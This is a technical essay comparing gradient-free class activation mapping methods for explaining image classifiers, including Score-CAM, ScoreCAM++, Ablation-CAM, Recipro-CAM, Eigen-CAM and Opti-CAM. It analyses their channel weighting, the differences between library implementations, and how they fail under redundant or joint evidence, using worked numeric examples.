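| How the weights are set | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in logit | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Gain in probability | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
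| Softmax across channels, from logits | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Softmax across channels, from probabilities | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the third channel gets a fifth of the weight, although its region gives "dog" a probability of only 0.05. The ratio between two weights is $e^{p_1-p_2}$, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so one channel's weight can be at most $e$ (about 2.72) times another's.

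Applying a softmax to probabilities is a serious limitation in a layer with 512 channels. Suppose the target class has a probability of 1 for one channel's masked image and 0 for all the others. That channel's weight is $e/(e+511)$, or 0.0053, while each of the others gets 0.0019. The 511 channels that contributed nothing receive 99.5% of the total weight. The heatmap is then almost the plain average of all the activation maps, which is the same for every class. It shows where the layer was active, regardless of how that activity affected the prediction.

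Logits can have the opposite effect. If one channel's logit is 10 higher than that of the 511 others, it gets 98% of the weight, and the heatmap is close to a single activation map. The concentration also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling a network's logits never changes which class it ranks first, but in the example above it would change the weights from 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 to 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0. Grad-CAM's map for the logit would stay the same, because the rescaling would undo the doubling of its weights.

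Wang and colleagues support their choice of "post-softmax" weights with a picture of a boxer and a tiger cat. When they used logits directly as weights, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals. With the softmax, it distinguished the cat from the dog. Either softmax could explain this. Imagine one channel whose mask reveals the dog, with logits of 12 for "boxer" and 6 for "tiger cat", and another whose mask reveals the cat, with logits of 5 and 7. For "tiger cat", the three kinds of weights are:

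| Weight for "tiger cat" | Mask reveals the dog | Mask reveals the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 7 |
| Softmax across channels, from logits | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Class probability, if these are the only classes | 0.002 | 0.88 |

The class probability separates the animals much more sharply because a higher score for the boxer lowers the probability of the cat. Wang and colleagues probably didn't put probabilities through the softmax across channels for this picture, because the resulting weights would have differed by at most a factor of $e$, making a clean separation hard to achieve.

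The previous section's objection, that logits contain a part with no effect on the probabilities, also applies to Score-CAM. Adding the same amount to a channel's learned weights for all classes, as Oh and Noh do, changes every class's logit equally, in proportion to that channel's mean activation. The mean activation differs between masked images, so the change doesn't cancel in the softmax across channels. Two networks with identical probabilities for every image could therefore have different Score-CAM maps.

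Using each masked image's class probability directly as the weight avoids this problem, the factor of $e$, and the dependence on how many logits a channel is ahead. It is equivalent to taking the softmax of the log probabilities across channels, since $e^{\ln p}=p$. The weights still can't be negative unless one subtracts a baseline.

### What the software computes

Most people run Score-CAM from a library, and the libraries implement it differently. Wang and colleagues' code repository links to several implementations, including pytorch-grad-cam, TorchCAM, InterpretDL and tf-keras-vis.

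The pytorch-grad-cam code uses the model's raw output for the class, which is a logit unless the model ends in a softmax. It subtracts no baseline and applies the softmax across channels. Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.methods.activation* (2020), from the TorchCAM library, also uses the raw output, but subtracts the score of the unmasked image instead of a blank one. Subtracting the same score from every channel doesn't change the softmax, so the two libraries should give almost the same weights, differing only because they enlarge and rescale the maps in slightly different ways.

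InterpretDL and tf-keras-vis use the class probability of each masked image directly as the weight:

| Version | Score | Baseline | Softmax across channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' definition | probability | blank image | no |
| Wang and colleagues' pseudocode | logit | blank image, but it cancels | yes |
| pytorch-grad-cam | model output, usually a logit | none | yes |
| TorchCAM | model output, usually a logit | unmasked image, but it cancels | yes |
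| InterpretDL | probability | none | no |
| tf-keras-vis | probability | none | no |

The formal definition allows a channel to have a negative weight, but none of the four libraries follows it. When the activation maps are taken after a ReLU, the final ReLU has no effect in any of the libraries, and InterpretDL's developers have commented it out.

If a model already ends in a softmax, three of the libraries limit how much the channel weights can differ. In pytorch-grad-cam and TorchCAM, the softmax across channels then receives probabilities, so no weight can be more than $e$ times another. The tf-keras-vis code applies its own softmax over classes to the model's output, so the scores go through softmax twice. With 1,000 classes, the second softmax divides $e^{p_c}$ by a sum that always lies between about 1,001 and 1,002, so the weights are almost exactly proportional to $e^{p_c}$ and the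 same limit applies. Users can avoid this by removing the model's final softmax.

These differences make published results harder to compare. A paper that reports a score for "Score-CAM" may have tested weights proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$, to the class probability or to $e^{\text{probability}}$, and the last hardly distinguishes between channels.

### Min-max rescaling and ScoreCAM++

The rescaling in step 3 affects the weights too, because it decides what each masked image looks like. Three activation maps show how:

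$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\3&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.04\\0.03&0.03\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{all become}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The left channel is strongly active everywhere, yet its mask blanks the lower half of the image. The middle channel is barely active, and its small variations may be noise, but it gets the same mask and therefore the same weight. This does limited harm because the final sum uses the original activation maps, where the middle channel's values are a hundred times smaller than the left channel's.

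Channels that are inactive everywhere need special treatment because the formula divides by the channel's range, which is zero. InterpretDL skips the rescaling for such a channel, and tf-keras-vis adds a tiny number to the denominator. An older copy of the pytorch-grad-cam code has no safeguard, so an all-zero map leads to 0/0. This undefined value passes through the network into the softmax and makes every channel's weight undefined.

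Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable or Deceptive?*, replace the min-max rescaling with the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, in a method they call ScoreCAM++. They apply tanh both to the masks and to the activation maps in the final sum:

$$H^k=\tanh(U(A^k)),\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c\tanh(A^k)\Big)$$

For positive inputs, tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. An activation of 0.05 stays at about 0.05, while 1 becomes 0.76, 2 becomes 0.96 and 5 becomes 0.9999. Mitra and colleagues call this gating, because it keeps weak activations low and maps strong ones close to 1. This solves the problem of the barely active channel, because its masked image is now almost blank. Tanh also gives an inactive channel a mask of zeros without any division.

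Tanh nearly erases the difference between large activations, such as 2 and 8, although Mitra and colleagues want to increase the contrast between important and unimportant regions. They also apply tanh in the final sum, so the difference isn't restored there. In a network with the simple head, a cell with an activation of 8 contributes four times as much to the logit as a cell of the same channel with an activation of 2, but the ScoreCAM++ map would show them as almost equal. How much this matters depends on the typical size of the activations, which varies between networks and layers. If the maps come from before a ReLU, tanh can also produce negative mask values, which invert the colors of the image relative to the average gray instead of hiding them.

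Mitra and colleagues compared the methods by keeping only the part of each image that the heatmap highlights. "Average drop" is the average percentage fall in the class score, counting rises as zero, and "increase" is the percentage of images whose score rises.

| Network and images | Average drop, Score-CAM | Average drop, ScoreCAM++ | Increase, Score-CAM | Increase, ScoreCAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
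| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 8.48 | 4.17 | 31.15 | 43.75 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 12.75 | 7.28 | 26.75 | 38.25 |
| ResNet-18, cats and dogs | 6.89 | 3.29 | 39.25 | 50.25 |
| VGG-19, cats and dogs | 7.33 | 3.24 | 47.05 | 60.95 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 19.31 | 6.52 | 29.75 | 36.35 |

ScoreCAM++ did better in every row, but a further experiment suggests that better channel weights are not the main reason. With tanh only in the masks, the average drop for VGG-19 on ImageNet was 9.76%. Applying tanh in the final sum as well leaves the channel weights as they were, and it cut the drop to 4.28%. (Mitra and colleagues do not explain why this figure differs from the 7.28% in their main comparison, which seems to use the same setup.)

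Tanh in the final sum probably helps because it makes moderately active cells nearly as bright as the most active ones, so multiplying the image by the heatmap leaves more of it visible. Mitra and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that Augmented Grad-CAM++, a gradient-based method, highlights larger areas than their method but has a higher (worse) average drop, 10.46% for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A large area therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, but it can still help.

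They also removed the highlighted parts and measured how far the logit fell in VGG-19. It fell by 9.65 with ScoreCAM++ and by 7.89 with Score-CAM. Augmented Grad-CAM++ came second, with 9.08, as one would expect if removing a larger area simply lowers the logit more. Comparing maps that hide equal amounts of the image would test whether area explains these results.

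## Ablation-CAM and other ways to weight channels without gradients

Score-CAM tests a channel by showing the network only the region where that channel was active. One can also alter the activation maps instead of the image, or remove something instead of keeping it. The main alternatives differ in what they change and what they measure:

| Method | What it changes | What determines the heatmap |
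|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | Image: keeps one channel's region | Class score of each masked image |
| Ablation-CAM | Activation maps: sets one of them to zero | Fall in the class score |
| Recipro-CAM | Activation maps: keeps one position in all of them | Class probability for each position |
| Eigen-CAM | Nothing | Strongest shared pattern in the activation maps |
| Opti-CAM | Image: keeps the region of the combined map | Channel weights that maximize the class score |

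### Removing one channel

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, set one activation map to zero, leave the others as they are and run the head again. If $y$ is the original class score and $y_k$ is the score without channel $k$, the channel weight is

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{y-y_k}{y}$$

When the class score is positive, Ablation-CAM gives a channel a positive weight if removing it lowers the score and a negative weight if removing it raises the score. It doesn't apply a softmax across channels, so it can subtract evidence against the class, which the common Score-CAM libraries can't.

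Take the fur and grass maps from the first section, with learned weights of 2 and −1 for "dog" and a logit of 1. Without the fur map the logit is −2, and without the grass map it is 3. The channel weights are therefore 3 and −2, and the weighted sum is

$$3A^1-2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}12&2\\-4&-8\end{pmatrix}$$

CAM, which is exact for this head, gives 8 and 2 in the upper row and −2 and −4 in the lower. The two maps are similar but not proportional. Removing map $k$ lowers the logit by $w_k^c$ times the map's mean. This drop accurately measures the channel's contribution, but it already includes how active the channel was, so using it to weight the activation map counts the activity twice. With learned weights of 3 and 2 and mean activations of 0.5 and 2, the channel weights have a ratio of 1.5 to 4 instead of 3 to 2. Dividing each weight by the map's mean would recover CAM.

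In practice the difference seems small. Desai and Ramaswamy expected Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM to perform almost equally on ResNet-50, which has no hidden layers in its head. When they kept only the 20% of pixels that each map highlighted most in ImageNet photographs, the class probability fell by an average of 31.0% with Ablation-CAM and 31.7% with Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, where they kept 30%, the results differed more, with drops of 38.9% and 43.4%. They kept the same number of pixels for both methods, so neither could gain from highlighting a larger area.

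The denominator $y$ is the same for every channel, so rescaling the heatmap normally cancels it. But if $y$ is a negative logit, it reverses the sign of every weight. Suppose the logit for "cat" is −2 and removing a channel lowers it to −3. The channel supported "cat", but its weight is (−2 + 3)/(−2) = −0.5. Dividing by the absolute value of $y$ would avoid this.

Setting a map to zero can also give the head an input unlike any it received in training. *DecomCAM* (2024) suggests that this is why Ablation-CAM was an outlier in tests on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

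### Keeping a region or losing a channel

Score-CAM measures the score when only one region remains, and Ablation-CAM measures how much the score falls when one channel is removed. These two kinds of test can give opposite results when the score depends on features in combination. Suppose the score is 1 if an ear and a snout are both present and 0 otherwise. A keep-only test gives the ear no credit, because the ear alone scores 0, while a removal test gives it full credit, because removing it lowers the score from 1 to 0. The same holds for the snout, so the credits add up to 0 in the keep-only test and 2 in the removal test, although the score is 1.

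Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging a feature's effect over every possible order of adding the features. The ear adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it gets 0.5, as does the snout. With 512 channels, there are far too many orders to try. LIFT-CAM approximates Shapley values with DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. Eshghi and colleagues report that LIFT-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on a sample of ImageNet images when pixels were restored or removed in order of brightness.

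Another difference is that Score-CAM changes the image, while Ablation-CAM changes the activations inside the network. Revealing the ear in the image also reveals everything else in that region, including the texture of the fur, and all the channels respond. Score-CAM's weight therefore mostly reflects the region. Zeroing the ear channel leaves a fur channel active on the same ear, so Ablation-CAM measures the effect of the ear channel alone. Both methods still have the problem that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, because they apply one weight to a whole activation map.

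### Testing positions instead of channels

Byun and Lee (2022), in *Recipro-CAM*, avoid that problem by doing without channel weights. They keep one position in all the activation maps, set every other position to zero and run the head. The class probability becomes the heatmap's value at that position:

$$R_{ij}^c=p_c\big(A\circ M^{ij}\big)$$

Here $M^{ij}$ is a mask with a 1 at position $(i,j)$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p_c$ is the probability that the head computes from the masked activation maps. The finished heatmap is $R^c$ rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Recipro-CAM is thus not a CAM in the strict sense of a weighted sum of activation maps, but with the simple head it comes close. If only one position remains and the bias is zero, the logit is

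$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

which is CAM's value at that position divided by the constant $Z$. Recording logits would therefore reproduce CAM's map before the ReLU. Recording probabilities adds a comparison with the other classes. In the example where fur supported "dog" and "cat" equally and only grass favored "dog", the probabilities of "dog" are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.73\\0.73&0.88\end{pmatrix}$$

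The map peaks on the grass, like the probability version of Grad-CAM.

A head with hidden layers can combine positions, in which case this test misses evidence that depends on two positions together. If the ear and the snout are in different cells, the head never receives both at once. Byun and Lee also tried masks that include the neighboring cells, and their results hardly changed. But they used ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whose heads add up the positions before the softmax, so this doesn't show whether including neighboring cells would matter for VGG-16.

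Recipro-CAM is fast because it needs few runs and each run covers only the head. ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels in its last layer, so Recipro-CAM runs the head 49 times while Score-CAM runs the whole network 2,048 times. Byun and Lee report that Recipro-CAM runs about 148 times as fast as Score-CAM.

The main measure of quality is ADCC, a harmonic mean of three measures. A map scores well if the class score drops little when only the highlighted area remains, if the map changes little when the method is rerun on the masked image, and if little of the map is bright. On ResNet-50 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Recipro-CAM scored 80.8 and Score-CAM 78.1. Recipro-CAM led only because its bright areas were smaller. Its average drop was worse, at 15.7% against 8.6%, and its maps were slightly less stable. Someone who cares more about keeping the evidence for the class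 than about compact maps could reasonably prefer Score-CAM.

### Leaving out the class score

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, don't test anything. They arrange the activation maps as the columns of a matrix $O$, with one row per position, and factorize it by singular value decomposition:

$$O=U\Sigma V^T,\qquad L=Ov_1=\sum_k v_{1k}A^k$$

The entries of $v_1$, the first column of $V$, are the channel weights. Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, these give the combined map with the largest sum of squares. Channels therefore get large weights when they are strongly active, especially in the same places as other channels.

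No class appears in the formula, so an image has one Eigen-CAM map for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For the fur and grass maps, the weights are 0.53 and 0.85, and the map is

$$0.53A^1+0.85A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2.10&2.75\\1.70&3.40\end{pmatrix}$$

The Eigen-CAM map peaks on the grass, which is right for the network in the first section that treats grass as a sign of dogs, but wrong for the one that treats it as evidence against them. Eigen-CAM produces the same map for both networks because their activation maps are the same. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) likewise notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect a contribution to the class prediction.

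Bany Muhammad and Yeasin see Eigen-CAM's independence from the classifier as an advantage. They used DeepFool, which makes small changes to pixels, to get VGG-16 to misclassify photographs. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical and still highlighted the object. This is useful for finding objects, but the map fails as an explanation because it doesn't show why the prediction changed.

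Their main results are also about localization. On ImageNet with VGG-16, boxes drawn around Eigen-CAM's bright areas had an error rate of 47.7%, against 56.5% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-101, Eigen-CAM did worse than the original CAM, at 55.3% against 48.3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they scored Eigen-CAM on all images and the other methods only where the network had predicted the right class. If misclassified images counted as errors for the other methods, as seems likely, Eigen-CAM had an advantage.

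### Searching for the weights

Score-CAM scores each channel's mask separately and never checks how the network responds to the combined map. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, make the combined map the target. For each image they look for the channel weights $\alpha$ that give the masked image the highest logit:

$$\alpha^*=\arg\max_{\alpha}\; f_c\Big(X\circ n\Big(U\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)\Big)\Big)$$

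As before, $U$ enlarges the map to the size of the image, and $n$ normalizes it so that it can serve as a mask. The search starts from some set of weights, then repeatedly computes how the logit would change with each weight and adjusts the weights accordingly. Those rates of change are gradients, so Opti-CAM is not gradient-free, although, like Score-CAM, it is meant to find a region that produces a high score by itself. Euranova's software version, *muppet.explainers.opti cam*, uses a component called GradientCAMExplorer for the search.

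Unlike Grad-CAM, Opti-CAM uses gradients only to search for better weights, which it scores by the logit of an actual masked image. A poor gradient can still stop the search too early.

Zhang and colleagues report that Opti-CAM largely outperforms other CAM methods on several datasets by the most relevant classification measures. These measures include how much of the class score remains when only the highlighted area is shown. The search maximizes nearly the same quantity, so the good results partly follow from the method's design. The objective also differs from faithfulness. If the network used a cat in the background as evidence against "dog", the search will hide the cat because this raises the "dog" logit. The map then shows which part of the image most strongly supports "dog", which can differ from what the network used when given the whole image.

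### Repairs for noise and cost

In Score-CAM, the score of a masked image can depend on small details of the mask. Several methods keep the masking but try to fix this fault. In *SS-CAM*, Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) add random noise and average the scores over several noisy copies. They report better faithfulness and localization than Score-CAM on ImageNet validation images. IS-CAM, by Naidu and colleagues, instead averages the scores over a series of masks that grow from faint to full strength, so its weight depends less on how the network responds to any one mask.

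*BroadCAM* (2023) describes both as ways to get more complete visual explanations, though a more complete map isn't necessarily more faithful. Both methods also require more computation than Score-CAM. With ten copies per mask, VGG-16 would need 5,120 runs for one heatmap.

Feng, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-CAM*, cut the cost by sorting the activation maps into a few clusters of similar maps. They average the maps in each cluster, use each average $\bar A_q$ as a mask and run the network once per cluster. The heatmap is the average map of the highest-scoring cluster minus that of the lowest-scoring one, with a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 to balance them:

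$$L^c=\beta\,\bar A_{\text{best}}-(1-\beta)\,\bar A_{\text{worst}}$$

With six clusters, Cluster-CAM took 0.38 seconds per image, compared with 4.65 for Score-CAM, 2.21 for Ablation-CAM and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM needed 256 runs each, which suggests that Feng and colleagues timed them on AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels. On the ImageNet validation set, the average drop in the class score was 11.6% for Cluster-CAM and 12.2% for Score-CAM.

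The subtraction is harder to justify than the clustering, because one cluster always scores lowest, even if its region supports the class. If three clusters give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, Cluster-CAM subtracts the third and ignores the second. In a photograph of a guenon, an African monkey, the subtracted cluster lay on the face, so the heatmap showed only the forehead. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the guenon's resemblance to the black-faced langur. This is plausible, but a low score doesn't establish that the face counted against "guenon". The maps also changed visibly with the number of clusters, and the best number varied between images.

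gScoreCAM reduces the cost for CLIP by another route. It ranks the channels by gradient, keeps only the top ones and weights those by their Score-CAM scores. The target is the match between the image and a text prompt instead of a class score. Eshghi and colleagues report that this made Score-CAM about eight times faster on CLIP while it still localized objects well in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The final weights come from masking, but a channel whose gradient is misleadingly small never gets a test, so gScoreCAM can inherit the very errors that Score-CAM was meant to avoid.

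### Repairs for resolution and class separation

Smoothing and clustering leave the heatmap as coarse as the last convolutional layer. Poly-CAM adds detail by combining later layers, which supply the information about the class, with earlier ones, whose activation maps are finer. According to Eshghi and colleagues, the sharper maps remain competitive when pixels are restored or removed in order of their brightness in the heatmap. Fine detail can still mislead if it comes from edges that the later layers didn't use.

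Another fault is weak separation between classes in the same image. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, start from the fact that many channels are nearly duplicates. Removing one of them changes little, because the others still carry the same feature. For each channel, they therefore form a group of the 5% most similar channels, or about 26 in VGG-16, and take the average of two measurements:

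$$s_k=\tfrac12\Big(\big[f_c(X)-f_c^{\text{without group}}(X)\big]+f_c^{\text{only group}}(X)\Big)$$

This combines the removal test and the keep-only test, both applied to activation maps. They then rescale $s_k$ and Grad-CAM's weight $g_k$ to the range 0 to 1 and merge them into the final weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\hat g_k\,e^{\hat s_k}-0.5$$

FD-CAM is therefore a hybrid, and the gradient affects the weights more than the measured score does. The exponential lies between 1 and about 2.72, so the measured score can at most nearly triple the first term, while a small gradient can shrink that term to zero. Subtracting 0.5 allows negative weights, but a channel can get one just because its gradient is small compared with the others', even if the channel isn't evidence against the class.

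Li and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16. On 2,000 ImageNet images, they restored and removed pixels, starting with the brightest in the map, and subtracted the area under the removal curve from the area under the restoration curve. On PASCAL VOC 2007, where photographs often contain several classes, they counted how often the map's brightest point for a class fell inside a box around an object of that class.

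| Method | Restoration minus removal | Brightest point in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.424 | 81.2% |
| Score-CAM | 0.436 | 78.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.449 | 58.2% |
| FD-CAM | 0.453 | 83.7% |

Ablation-CAM was nearly the best on pixels but by far the worst at separating classes. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of score-based methods to low-scoring classes, such as a cat with a probability of 0.7% beside a dog with 97%, whose scores barely change when the input is altered. This makes sense for Score-CAM with a softmax across channels, because the softmax turns tiny differences into almost equal weights. It explains Ablation-CAM's result less well, because rescaling the map removes a small factor shared by all the weights. If the implementation used logits, the reversed signs for negative logits could partly explain the result.

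Finer-CAM keeps the method and changes the target. Instead of the logit of class $c$, it explains how far that logit is ahead of the logit of a similar class $r$. Applied to Score-CAM, it scores each masked image by

$$f_c(X\circ H^k)-f_r(X\circ H^k)$$

In the boxer and tiger cat example from the previous section, the logits for "tiger cat" were 6 with the dog revealed and 7 with the cat revealed. Subtracting the logits for "boxer", 12 and 5, gives −6 and 2. The difference also cancels any amount common to all logits.

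Eshghi and colleagues report that Finer-CAM improved localization for Score-CAM and for two gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. For two similar birds, Finer-CAM can remove the body shape they share and leave the markings that distinguish them. The choice of $r$ matters a lot because an unrelated class shares few features with $c$, leaving little to subtract.

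## When forward scores avoid saturation and when they fail

Ablation-CAM removes a channel to score it, which can fail in the same situation as the gradient. Score-CAM avoids this failure but is subject to the opposite one. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) therefore overstates the case for Ablation-CAM when it describes both methods as free from gradient saturation.

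### Redundant and joint evidence

Let $x_1$ stand for an ear and $x_2$ for a snout, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and consider two functions:

$$f_{\text{red}}=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad f_{\text{joint}}=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)$$

Both are 0 without either feature and 1 with both. In $f_{\text{red}}$ the evidence is redundant, because the ear or the snout alone is enough for the full score. In $f_{\text{joint}}$ one feature alone scores nothing. When both features are present, the tests give the ear the following credit, and the snout gets the same:

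| Test | Redundant evidence | Joint evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 | 1 |
| Removal, $f(1,1)-f(0,1)$ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Keep-only, $f(1,0)-f(0,0)$ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The function $f_{\text{red}}$ is the small saturated network from Shrikumar and colleagues described earlier. Ablation-CAM doesn't avoid this kind of saturation because it uses a removal test. A keep-only test like Score-CAM's avoids it because the test starts from the baseline, where adding a feature still raises the score.

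For joint evidence the results are reversed. This is no coincidence, since each function is the other with presence and absence swapped:

$$f_{\text{joint}}(x_1,x_2)=1-f_{\text{red}}(1-x_1,\;1-x_2)$$

Any keep-only test that handles redundancy well must handle joint evidence badly, because it scores each feature with the others removed. A feature that is sufficient by itself gets a high score even if another feature duplicates it, but a feature that only counts in combination with another gets a low score. Tests that remove one feature at a time have the opposite weakness.

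The resulting heatmap can be just as wrong as a saturated one. Suppose a grass channel adds 0.1 to $f_{\text{joint}}$, for a total score of 1.1. The keep-only gains are 0 for the ear, 0 for the snout and 0.1 for the grass. Under Score-CAM's formal definition, the map shows only the grass, as the gradient map did when the evidence was redundant. Some libraries apply a softmax across channels, which changes the weights to 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36. The ear and snout then reappear, but only because the softmax gives every channel some weight.

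*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods (2020)* treats removing a feature, including it alone and computing its Shapley value as different ways to summarize the same model. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the results from removing the feature and including it alone. With more features, averaging these two tests, as FD-CAM does, is not always enough. Suppose the score is 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Removing one of the three leaves the score at 1, and with only one feature present the score is 0. Both tests therefore give every feature 0, although each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

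*Explaining by Removing (2020)* describes the Shapley value as the most complete summary of how a model works, but also as slow to compute and sometimes hard for users to interpret. Faster approximations have their own weaknesses. DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, gives 0.5 to each feature in both examples above. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs of 3 and 2, its basic rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, although the Shapley values are 1 and 1.

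### Soft and overlapping masks

Score-CAM's masks fade regions gradually instead of switching features fully on or off, and an ear channel is often weakly active on the snout too. If the ear's mask leaves the snout at 0.4 of its strength, $f_{\text{joint}}$ is 0.4 instead of 0, and the ear gets partial credit. A channel active on the whole head would reveal both features and get full credit. Score-CAM may therefore miss less joint evidence than the strict keep-only test suggests.

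The overlap can give irrelevant channels credit when evidence is redundant. Suppose a grass channel's mask leaves the ear and the snout each at 0.6. Then $f_{\text{red}}$ is min(1, 1.2) = 1, and the grass gets as much credit as the ear, even if grass has no effect on the network's output. The masked image's score has itself saturated, so it is the same whether a mask reveals the evidence fully or just enough to reach 1.

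Real networks behave somewhat like this. Miglani and colleagues faded ImageNet photographs evenly to gray, the same gray that Score-CAM's masks produce. For a picture of a harvester, Inception-v3's logit rose mostly before the image reached a third of full strength, then stayed almost constant. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 also leveled off well before full strength. A mask that fades a dog by half may therefore lower the "dog" logit very little. Score-CAM's masks fade some parts of an image more than others, though, so the comparison isn't exact.

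Saturation in the convolutional layers matters most for Score-CAM on a ResNet or GoogLeNet. It doesn't affect Grad-CAM's weights at the last activation maps, but it does affect Score-CAM's weights, because Score-CAM runs every masked image through those layers.

### A check on VGG-16

Wang and colleagues' comparison with three channels could not show how often the head of a real network saturates. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) made a more suitable comparison in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*. They set VGG-16's last activation maps to zero one at a time and compared the fall in the logit with the channel's total contribution to the heatmap before the ReLU. They also checked whether the contributions of all channels added up to the logit.

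XGrad-CAM gives more weight to gradients in cells where the channel is active, so a channel's total contribution is the sum, over all cells, of activation times gradient. The XGrad-CAM paper's version of Ablation-CAM divides the fall in the logit when the channel is removed by the sum of the channel's activations, so it matches the removal test by construction.

| Method | Gap between the map's total and the logit, as a share of the logit | Average gap between a channel's total and the effect of removing it, in logits |
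|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.303 | 0.030 |
| Ablation-CAM, modified | 0.145 | 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.051 | 0.008 |

The gradients did fairly well once Fu and colleagues stopped averaging them evenly over the map. This averaging seems to cause more of the mismatch in Grad-CAM than saturation does. The first column also bears on redundancy. For $f_{\text{red}}$, the products of the derivatives and activations sum to 0 while the score is 1, a gap of 100%. For VGG-16, the average gap was only about 5%.

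These results make widespread saturation in VGG-16's head less likely, but they don't rule it out. Redundant evidence makes the total too small and joint evidence makes it too large, so the two errors can cancel. For example, $f_{\text{red}}(x_1,x_2)+f_{\text{joint}}(x_3,x_4)$ has a score of 2 when all four features are present, and both the derivatives and the removal effects are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Both gaps in the table would be zero, yet the map would leave out the first two features. The average gap of 0.008 logits is also hard to judge without knowing how much removing a channel typically lowers the logit.

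### Ablation-CAM with a linear head

With average pooling and one linear layer, CAM and Grad-CAM are exact for the logit, so a gradient-free method can at best match them. Ablation-CAM does not match them because it counts a channel's activity twice.

If $m_k$ is the mean of activation map $k$ and $S^c$ is the logit, the weight that Desai and Ramaswamy define becomes

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{w_k^c\,m_k}{S^c}$$

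The rescaling cancels the common divisor $S^c$ if it is positive, but not $m_k$, which differs between channels. Since the method multiplies the weight by the activation map, each channel's total brightness is proportional to $w_k^c m_k^2$ instead of $w_k^c m_k$. If two channels have equal learned weights and means of 0.5 and 2, they contribute to the logit in a ratio of 1 to 4, but to the map in a ratio of 1 to 16.

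Exact Shapley values for whole channels equal $w_k^c m_k$ with this head, so using them directly as channel weights causes the same double counting.

Fu and colleagues' modified version of Ablation-CAM avoids the problem, because dividing the drop in the logit by the sum of the channel's activations gives Grad-CAM's weight, $w_k^c/Z$. Their proof that CAM, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM produce identical maps for ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 applies only to this modified formula. They acknowledge the change in a footnote, but a reader who knows only the name "Ablation-CAM" could easily apply the proof to the original method.

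### Score-CAM with a linear head

Score-CAM's weights don't reduce to $w_k^c$ either, for a different reason. Masking the image with channel $k$'s map changes the activations of every channel. If $m_l^{(k)}$ is the mean of activation map $l$ for that masked image and $m_l^{(b)}$ is its mean for the baseline image, the gain in the logit is

$$g_k=\sum_l w_l^c\big(m_l^{(k)}-m_l^{(b)}\big)$$

This contains the learned weights of all the channels, and $w_k^c$ has no special role in it. To see what the gain measures, imagine an ideal network in which a mask reduces the activation maps exactly as it reduces the image and a blank image activates nothing. With $E_c=\sum_l w_l^c A^l$ for the CAM before its ReLU, the formula becomes

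$$g_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^k\,(E_c)_{ij}$$

So even under ideal conditions, the gain is the amount of evidence inside the channel's region, whichever channels supplied that evidence.

A channel that the network ignores can therefore get a large weight. Return to the fur and grass maps, with learned weights of 2 and −1 for "dog", and add a channel for brown, which is active on the dog's head in the upper left and on a patch of soil in the lower left:

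$$A^3=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its learned weight for "dog" is 0, so it doesn't affect the logit or the CAM. The ideal Score-CAM gains are 2.25 for fur, −1 for grass and 1.5 for brown. Using them as weights, without a softmax across channels, gives the map on the right:

$$E_c=\begin{pmatrix}8&2\\-2&-4\end{pmatrix},\qquad 2.25A^1-A^2+1.5A^3=\begin{pmatrix}15&2.5\\4&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

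The lower left cell counted against "dog", but Score-CAM shows it supporting "dog" more strongly than the fur in the upper right does. The brown channel got its weight from the dog's head, and Score-CAM applied that same weight to the soil.

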